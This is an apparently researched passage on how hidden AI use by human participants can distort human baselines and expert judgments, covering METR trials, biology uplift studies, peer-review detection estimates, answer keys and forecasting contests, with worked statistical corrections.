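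Hidden AI help has a larger effect when only successful attempts are counted. On the longer tasks, about half of attempts succeeded (286 of 558). Suppose 20% of attempts had hidden AI help, and those succeeded 90% of the time while the rest succeeded 50% of the time. The aided attempts would then make up 31% of the successes. If each took half as long as it would have without AI, the geometric mean of the completion times would fall by a factor of 0.5^0.31, or about 0.81. A model with a true time horizon of 10 hours would appear to have a horizon of 8.1 hours. At the current doubling time, that difference is just over a month of progress.

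Other problems with the human times are at least as large. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in some of METR's own code as the people who maintained it. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty in the human times could reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress and mostly had to stop at eight hours, so the times for successful attempts leave out the slowest workers.

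The growth rate is less sensitive to these errors than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could change more if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but the reanalysis couldn't test this. Hidden AI help would have a similar effect if people used it mainly on long tasks, where it saves the most work. The human times for those tasks would be too short, which would make the latest models' horizons too short and progress look slower than it is.

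### Developers who won't work without AI

METR has also run controlled trials, where the main problem has been people who openly refuse to work without AI. Its first trial, in early 2025, recruited 16 experienced software developers, according to Fortune. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

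METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR regards these results as unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study for the same reason. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because doing them by hand would take 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to decline.

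Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on each of 60 tasks and 60% on each of another 40, an average saving of 30% per task. If developers withhold half of the second group from the trial, the average among the remaining tasks is 22.5%. If they withhold all of it, the average is 10%. Dividing the measured average by one minus the share of tasks withheld doesn't correct the error, because the trial didn't measure how much time AI would have saved on those tasks.

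Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had banned AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest, the remaining times without AI are too short, which again makes AI look less useful.

METR's account doesn't list secret AI use among the trial's problems. Developers could avoid working without AI more easily by not submitting the task. Someone who dislikes working without AI may join and cheat if the ban is loosely enforced but stay away if it is strict, so stricter enforcement can replace contamination with selection bias. When a developer benefits from AI more than most, both problems lower the measured gain, and selection bias is harder to correct.

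METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the ban. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but would be less realistic than work on their own projects. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce selection among tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection among developers, since half of them would have to give up AI entirely. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary AI use, which don't require a ban but can't provide a randomised comparison.

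### Novices in biology

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether language models help novices with biology that could be misused, and they differed greatly in how they policed AI use in their control arms.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to a control arm that used the internet alone. The two arms worked in separate rooms on laptops and phones supplied by the study. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results for the control arm, and monitoring software logged which websites and applications people used. The team also blocked email and messaging, and didn't allow the control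 arm to post questions on forums.

The team had to rely on the control arm's honesty about using AI at home. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so people in the control arm knew how to use them. They also grew more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 said they had occasionally used AI for the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

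Others in the control arm may have used AI without admitting it. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 crowd workers flagged by the strictest rules admitted using AI. If the same proportion of users admitted it here, about 11 people, or 15% of the control arm, would have used it.

Even that would not explain the main result. Only 5.2% of the AI arm completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control arm, and dividing the difference by 0.85 would still leave the AI arm behind. The more serious limitation is that only nine people across both arms completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

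Hidden AI use matters more for the study's reassuring upper limit on AI's effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, and that an effect larger than 2.62 times was improbable. If the four control participants who admitted using AI had benefited as much as the AI arm, that upper limit would rise to about 2.9. If 15% of the control arm had benefited that much, it would rise to about 3.7. These are worst cases, since occasional use at home is unlikely to help as much as full access in the laboratory.

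*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten novices alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who did the coding tasks, each worked in only one condition, assigned at random. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

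This team mostly relied on instructions. It told people in the control condition not to use language models and to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study's platform logged every use of its own models but couldn't detect the use of a chatbot in another window, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such use. They argue that people had little reason to cheat because most of those doing the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. That argument is reasonable for the written tasks, but it doesn't cover the larger group that did the coding.

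The size of the effect limits how much cheating there could have been. The control group was only about 24% as accurate as the AI group. If cheaters used AI as effectively as the AI group did, they could have produced at most about 24% of the control group's answers, and that would require all its other answers to be wrong. A smaller share is possible. If it was 10%, the AI group was about 6.4 times as accurate as people working without AI.

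Contamination can't explain why the two trials reached such different results, because the trial with the stricter controls found the smaller effect. A more likely reason is that chatbots are better at answering questions on a screen than at teaching someone to keep cells alive in a laboratory.

### Question-answering tests and contest ratings

Many reports of human baselines on question-answering tests give too little information to judge the risk of hidden AI help. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test models with questions about images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. The audit didn't record AI use separately, so it doesn't show how many baselines banned chatbots. But a report that leaves out the time limit is unlikely to explain how the researchers enforced a ban.

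In the expert baselines that Zhang and colleagues used in their biology study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On three of the four tests with such a baseline, novices using AI outscored the experts. If some experts had secretly used AI too, the true gap between the novices and unaided experts would be even larger.

A rule like this is harder to follow than it used to be, because participants who search the web may read an AI summary at the top of the results without looking for one. A baseline can therefore contain AI help even if every participant was honest. Researchers who allow searching need to block these summaries, as Hong and colleagues did, or at least tell participants how to avoid them.

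Programming contests provide another human baseline. Sites such as Codeforces rate entrants with a system similar to chess Elo, and AI developers sometimes report the rating their model would earn. A rating measures how someone performs against the other entrants, so hidden AI help affects the ratings of even those who never use it.

Suppose a fifth of entrants start secretly using AI and each performs 400 rating points better. The average strength of the field rises by 80 points. If the rating system keeps the average rating the same, an honest entrant and a model in the same contests will each eventually drop by about 80 points, even if their skill hasn't changed. A developer could compare the model with entrants in contests held before chatbots were available, but those problems and solutions have been public for years and may be in the model's training data. Contests held in a supervised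 room avoid both problems, but far fewer people take part.

### What the reporting standards ask for

For a human baseline, STREAM asks developers to report, at a minimum, the number of participants and their qualifications, a summary of their scores, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, developers should also explain how they recruited and motivated participants, how much time participants actually spent, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers should also report if they noticed participants failing to follow instructions.

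These requirements would reveal whether a baseline allowed AI, but not whether participants obeyed a ban. STREAM gives an invented example of good reporting in which 15 experts have internet access "excluding AI assistance tools". They work remotely, earn $200 an hour and can get a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. The example doesn't mention any check on whether they used AI. A developer that never looked for AI use would have no problem to report and could still get full credit.

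STREAM recommends strong incentives so that people try hard, but a bonus for high scores also rewards secret AI use, especially when people work at home. Zhang and colleagues treated the lack of a bonus as a safeguard against cheating, but a critic could doubt that the control group did its best without one. Bonuses are safer when participants are supervised, because it is harder for them to use AI secretly.

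STREAM refers readers to a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues for more detailed guidance, including a checklist for human baselines. Citing their work, STREAM recommends that researchers calculate in advance how many participants they need, define what they mean by "expert" or "average", give people and models comparable tests, and report human scores with the same statistics as the model's. Small samples were a frequent problem in the baselines Wei and colleagues examined, and hidden help is more dangerous in a small sample because one person can noticeably shift the average.

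Developers don't yet consistently follow even the existing recommendations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard, and found that many of the recommended details were included inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The standard could usefully add how researchers checked for AI use and how many attempts they excluded. METR's paper on time horizons already describes its checks.

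### Comparing the remedies

Supervised sessions deal with the problem most directly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers need to observe participants directly in laboratory trials anyway, to collect data and keep people safe. The main drawback is that supervision takes a lot of time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours. Supervision may also discourage people who dislike working without AI, although it didn't seem to cause extra dropouts in that trial. Twelve people in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm stopped early or missed too many sessions.

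A cheaper option is to supervise only some of the participants and use them to check the rest. Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to a supervised room, to unsupervised work at home or to a group that openly uses AI, and the groups average 60, 67.5 and 85. The share of hidden use at home is then approximately:

(home − supervised) / (aided − supervised) = 7.5 / 25 = 30%

With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points between people, the difference of 7.5 has a standard error of 3, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. But people may also work better at home because it is quieter or they have their own equipment, and that advantage would be included in the formula's estimate of AI use.

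Human baselines collected before ChatGPT need no supervision to rule out its use, and they suit tests that haven't changed since, such as older exams. But models may have been trained on the questions and answers, which would raise their scores and exaggerate their lead over humans. These baselines also don't exist for the long, difficult tasks that developers now need to test the best models.

Some researchers estimate human performance instead of measuring it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI. Participants' hidden AI use can't contaminate such estimates, but the model's estimates of how long people take may be wrong.

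The remaining option is to report an openly AI-aided baseline beside the unaided one. In the running example, a reader would see that the model's 70 lies between 60 for people alone and 85 for people with AI. The 85 is also the aided score that the correction formula needs. An aided score isn't necessarily an upper limit on what AI can do, since in Zhang and colleagues' study the models alone often outscored the novices who used them. An aided baseline goes out of date quickly, so a report should name the models that people used and the date. The unaided baseline is still necessary and still needs protection from hidden help.

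The choice of baseline depends on the decision it will inform. STREAM describes trials of AI assistance as comparisons with the tools people already have, such as internet search. Those tools now include chatbots. A company that wants to know how much danger a new model adds should therefore compare it with the models already available, which means the control arm should use AI openly. The company still needs people who work without AI if it wants to know whether its model has reached human ability, or how much AI as a whole has increased the danger.

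## Hidden AI help in expert answer keys, rubrics, reviews and forecasts

Hidden AI help is hardest to detect in the work of experts. A project may employ only a few specialists, who each produce a dozen or two items, and their unaided work is fluent and usually correct, like a good chatbot's. Suppose a specialist answering 20 questions would match a leading model on 85% of them if working unaided and on 95% if copying. The expected number of matches for unaided work is 17, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so a copier's 19 matches give a z-score of only about 1.25.

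For most expert tasks, investigators also lack a large collection of work known to have been done without AI to use for comparison. Peer review is an exception, because some machine learning conferences have published their reviews since well before ChatGPT, so researchers know how reviewers wrote without it.

### Measuring AI use from word frequencies

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated AI use across a whole body of reviews without classifying individual reviews. The method relies on adjectives that AI models overuse. "Meticulous", for example, was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence from the 2024 reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as in one from earlier reviews.

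To illustrate the principle with one word, suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 1.9% of the sentences in a new set of reviews, the AI share is (1.9 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 10%. The same correction turns a detector's flags into a base rate.

To use all the adjectives at once, the team measured how often each one appeared in old human reviews and in reviews that ChatGPT wrote of the same kind of paper. These frequencies give every sentence x two probabilities, P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if an AI did. The estimated AI share is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the value that maximises:

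Σ ln[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)], where the sum covers all the sentences

The team tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true values. For reviews written in 2023, the estimated AI share ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of sentences, depending on the conference. The estimate for ICLR was 10.6%, compared with a false reading of 1.6% for the previous year's reviews, which predate ChatGPT. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant increase.

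Using ChatGPT only to correct grammar barely changed the estimate, but reviews it expanded from a reviewer's outline counted as AI writing. The 10.6% therefore includes text from reviewers who formed their own opinions. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews where the reviewer reported low confidence.

The method needs reference text from the models that reviewers use, and it becomes less accurate if people start to avoid the telltale words. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied it to ICLR 2025 with reference text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They counted a review as AI-aided if its estimated AI share exceeded 15%, and 26.65% of reviews passed that threshold, almost twice the previous year's figure. This is a share of reviews, so it isn't comparable with the 10.6% of sentences.

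### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates mostly come from classifiers, and they disagree widely. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two of them, MELD and GigaCheck, with thresholds that flagged only 0.1% of reviews from before 2023. (ICLR's reviewers work in the autumn before the conference, so the 2027 reviews date from late 2026.)

| Reviews | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
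|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| ICML 2025 | 35.5% | 16.6% |
| ICML 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% |

MELD flags more reviews than GigaCheck partly because it is more sensitive to AI polishing. In tests, MELD flagged all of the fully AI-written reviews by five models and 39.5% of human reviews that an AI had polished. GigaCheck flagged 65.6% and 7.7%. But these rates can't fully explain the gap. If MELD's test rates held for ICLR 2027, at least 38% of those reviews would be fully AI-written, and GigaCheck, at its own test rates, should have flagged at least 30% of all reviews. It flagged about half that. GigaCheck may miss text from the newest models, reviewers may edit more heavily with AI than the test did, or MELD may flag too many human reviews. Gusev warns that MELD's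 training data may include some of the old reviews used to set its threshold, which would make the threshold too low.

Detectors agree more on whether AI was involved than on how much it wrote. Pangram ran its own detector on ICLR 2026 reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated and over half as having some AI involvement. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared that detector with a new one on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's detector classed 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated and another 32% as AI-refined, while the new one classed 5% as fully AI-generated and 61% as AI-refined. More than half of the reviews therefore probably involved AI, but the share written entirely by AI could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%.

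Some of this help was disclosed and permitted. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, but the classifiers don't show which reviewers met those conditions. ICML gives a better measure of rule-breaking because it assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned all AI use. Other reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to evaluate a paper or draft a review.

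*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures of AI use under the ban. The conference's hidden instructions caught about 1.5% of the reviews. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Pangram classed about 48% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed. The survey figure is 15 times the hidden-instruction figure and is probably still too low, because the survey left out reviewers who had already been caught and some others may not have admitted using AI. Pangram's figure may be too high, because the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers.

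### What AI help does to scores

AI-aided reviews tend to give higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports Pangram's finding that fully human reviews for ICLR 2026 gave an average score of about 4.1 and fully AI-generated ones 4.4. Sharma and colleagues found that at earlier ICLR conferences, AI-aided reviews scored papers written without AI 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-aided papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favouritism towards AI writing disappeared once they accounted for the quality of the papers, because AI-aided reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general and more of the AI-aided papers were weak.

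When Sharma and colleagues had models write entire reviews, the ratings clustered so tightly that they hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers who used AI distinguished them much better. If an AI company's experts grade responses on a numerical scale, grades copied entirely from a model could therefore hide real differences in quality.

These comparisons can't show that AI caused the leniency, because lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI. A randomised trial by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, ICML randomly moved 1,686 to the AI ban and left 15,191 under the limited-use policy. Average scores on a six-point scale were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under limited use, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the limited-use policy were about 7% longer.

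The trial compared policies, however, and many reviewers ignored the ban. By Pangram's classification, the ban reduced the share of reviews with AI involvement only from 63% to 41%. If AI help raised the score of each aided review by 0.2 points, the two groups of papers would differ by about 0.04 points, roughly the trial's margin of error. The result shows that banning AI made little difference to ICML's decisions, but it doesn't rule out a small effect from AI help like those in the other studies.

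### What AI help does to critiques

Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper partly because different people notice different problems. Gusev, who discloses that AI models wrote all of the study's code and text, used a language model to list the problems in each review and match those that appeared in more than one. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. For example, if one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

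At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews listed as many problems as before, but a paper's third review added 5.46 problems that the first two had not listed, down from 6.12. A change in the review form may be partly responsible. In 2027 ICLR asked for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which could have directed reviewers to the same main flaws.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes the effect of the form. In 2026 and 2027, two such reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when MELD flagged both than when it flagged neither. The shared wording of AI text explains only a small part of this difference. When a model polished or rewrote old human reviews without changing their substance, the overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

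Overlap between unflagged reviews also increased, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have asked a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then described them in their own words.

### How much a panel loses

When experts rely on the same model, they also share its errors, and averaging their answers no longer removes them. If n experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

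n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8:

| Correlation between errors | What ten experts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts provide no more information than two independent ones.

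A few copiers can greatly weaken a panel. If four of the ten experts submit the same chatbot's answer and the other six work independently, the panel is equivalent to 100 / (4² + 6), or about 4.5, independent experts, assuming that the chatbot is as accurate as one expert. Removing the four would raise that to six, and keeping one copy of the chatbot's answer would raise it to seven.

The formula requires the correlation between errors, which is hard to measure because experts also agree when they are right. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that scores from simulated AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If the 0.49 came entirely from shared errors, ten AI reviewers would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Some of the correlation must come from real differences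 between papers, so the true number is probably higher.

Unaided reviewers agree surprisingly little. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that two readings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.27 in the 2023 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. A conference might be wrong to welcome higher agreement as a sign of better reviewing, because agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how reviewers' scores converge during discussion, without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. In the simulation for 2025, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that deserved their place fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

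### Answer keys and rubrics

An answer key that contains answers copied from a chatbot favours that chatbot. Suppose two models are equally good, and each would score 76% against an honest key. If 20% of the key comes from the first model, which agrees with its own earlier answers 95% of the time, and the second model agrees with them 75% of the time, the scores are:

- first model: 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 95 = 79.8%
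- second model: 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 75 = 75.8%

The four-point lead comes entirely from the copied answers.

If a test's makers keep only questions on which a leading model's answer differs from the key, they also unintentionally remove most answers in the key that were copied from that model. But this filter keeps a wrong answer copied from a different model if the leading model gets the question right, and the finished test then marks the correct answer as a mistake.

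A rubric's list of criteria resembles the list of problems in a peer review. If three specialists write criteria for the same task with help from the same chatbot, the third will probably add fewer new ones, as the third reviewer did at ICLR. The criteria may also be so general that they fit every task and do little to separate good answers from bad ones. Baumann and colleagues found that one simulated AI reviewer used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

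Companies can't rely on specialists to follow a rule about AI just because they are professionals. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees admitted using AI against their organisation's policy, and over half had presented AI output as their own. Rules that allow some uses are also easy to break. Among ICML reviewers who could use AI for reading and polishing, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, often because of workload or uncertainty about where the limit was. A company that lets specialists polish a rubric with AI but wants them to write the criteria themselves should expect similar problems.

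The best check on an answer key is to have another specialist answer a random sample of the questions under supervision. Where the specialist disagrees with the key and the key turns out to be wrong, the company can compare the error with the answers of popular chatbots. Suppose a sample of 40 questions reveals four mistakes in the key, and three of them match the same chatbot's mistakes. If an honest specialist's mistake would match that chatbot's 20% of the time, at least three of the four would match by chance about 3% of the time. This evidence is too weak to accuse anyone, especially if the company tried several chatbots, but it justifies checking the rest of the key.

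### Forecasters and expert surveys

Forecasting contests between people and AI systems also provide human baselines, and readers may assume that the people worked alone. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") with the ten best AI bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their summer lead at 0.26 points. Neither lead was statistically significant. A year earlier, the Pros had led by 20 points.

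For a yes-or-no question that turns out to be "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities. A 20-point lead is therefore like giving the correct answer a probability of 61% when the bots give it 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

Unless a competition has its own terms, Metaculus's general competition rules let people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. In its published method for the spring comparison, Metaculus doesn't say whether the Pros could use AI. The Pros had three days per question, during which they could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so one forecaster's AI-aided estimate could have influenced the whole team.

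If AI advice improved the Pros' summer forecasts by more than this small gap of 0.26 points per question, unaided Pros would have finished behind the bots. The contest is still a fair test of whether bots beat professionals who work as they normally do. To test whether bots beat unaided people, it would have to ban the Pros from using AI and have some way to enforce the ban.

Older forecasts are less likely to contain good AI advice, but they go out of date. ForecastBench, another comparison between people and AI, uses superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with current models, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026, when the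 superforecasters would have much better AI models available than in 2024.

Forecasts can at least be scored once the outcome is known, but hidden help may never come to light in a survey that asks experts how likely some distant event is. Suppose 30 of 100 experts submit the same chatbot's estimate. If the chatbot is about as accurate as one expert, the survey is only as precise as one with 10,000 / (30² + 70), or about 10, independent experts, and its true margin of error is about three times the reported one.

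### When the aided judgment is better

AI help can also make an expert more accurate. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, which openly supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. In 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. According to Baumann and colleagues, respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors.

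AI help that makes each expert more accurate can still make a panel's average less accurate. Suppose each expert's estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, and a model's estimate has an error of 5. An expert who copies the model halves their error. But the average of ten independent experts has an error of 10 / √10, or about 3.2 points, while the average of ten experts who all copy the model has an error of 5.

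Whether copying the model makes a panel more or less accurate depends on how independent the experts were to begin with. People who trained at the same universities and read the same papers make some of the same mistakes. If their errors already have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten unaided experts has an error of 6.1 points, and copying the model would improve the panel.

When a single specialist writes a factual answer key, there are no other experts' answers to keep independent, so AI help that makes the answers more accurate improves the key, unless someone uses it to grade the model that the specialist used. A survey of professional opinion, like one of public taste, is meant to record what the respondents think, so a chatbot's answer is the wrong data even if it is accurate.

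A project that wants accuracy can have each expert answer alone first, then openly add the model's answer as one more opinion. If the ten experts' errors are independent of one another and of the model's, the best weighted average of all eleven answers has an error of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the experts' average and 5 for the model.
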